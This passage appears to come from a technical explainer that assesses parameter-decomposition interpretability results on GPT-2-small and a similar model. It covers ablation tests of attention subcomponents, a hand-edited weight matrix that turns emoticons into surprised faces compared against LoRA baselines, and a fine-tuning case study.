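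This test measures when a piece is important, but gives little evidence of what the piece does or whether the original network contains it. The shortcut that SPD wrote into GPT-2-small's last layer to produce the word "golf" would be very easy to interpret. A lookup table entry that covered a narrow group of similar sentences would probably score well too. Transcoders also do well on this test, and their features don't have to sum to anything.

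Removing an interpretable piece from the original model is a stronger test. One query subcomponent in the second layer seemed to make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing it sharply reduced attention to those tokens, while removing most of the other query subcomponents changed the average attention very little. The recent-token subcomponent's weights are spread over several attention heads, so analyzing each head separately could easily have missed that they belong together.

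The same subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens, though, and the key subcomponent it works with is important on 99.8%. According to a comment below Bushnaq and colleagues' post, the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if all of them were in use at every position. Minimality does not favor separating them, because the number of active pieces stays high however they are divided. A piece could therefore combine several such mechanisms and still look like a single mechanism in this test.

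### Rewriting the emoticons

If the subcomponents are real parts of the model, it should be possible to change its behaviour by editing one. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the third layer that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley. They kept the vector $\vec V$, which detects the emoticon, and replaced $\vec U$ with a vector that makes the letter "o" more likely, so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edited matrix is

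$$W' = W - \Big(\vec U + \alpha\, \frac{\vec u_o}{\lVert \vec u_o \rVert}\Big) \vec V^\top ,$$

where $\vec u_o$ is the direction that the model's output stage reads as "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength. (The minus sign is right because this subcomponent's reading is negative on emoticons.)

The hand edit worked but had some side effects. As a baseline, Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRA adapters, which are small, low-rank weight changes learned from examples. With ten examples, the adapters had fewer side effects than the hand edit on nearby tokens but more on text in general. With 947 examples, they did better on both. The researchers call the investigation very preliminary and the example cherry-picked, since the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons.

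The edit mainly tests $\vec V$. It works if $\vec V$ responds to emoticons and little else, and the new vector is strong enough to dominate what follows. The edit could still work if the old $\vec U$ had the wrong length or even a somewhat wrong direction. Someone could also find a suitable $\vec V$ without any decomposition, by training a simple emoticon detector on the activations. Deleting the subcomponent and checking whether the model loses only its ability to complete emoticons would better test whether the whole subcomponent is a mechanism.

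*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon case study, used the same model and decomposition for fine-tuning, partly as a sanity check on the components. In one experiment, performance improved when training used only the subcomponent whose description mentioned German exclusively. This suggests the descriptions are useful for choosing where to intervene. But fine-tuning can change a subcomponent to suit the new task, so it could produce a good result even if the original subcomponent wasn't one of the network's mechanisms.
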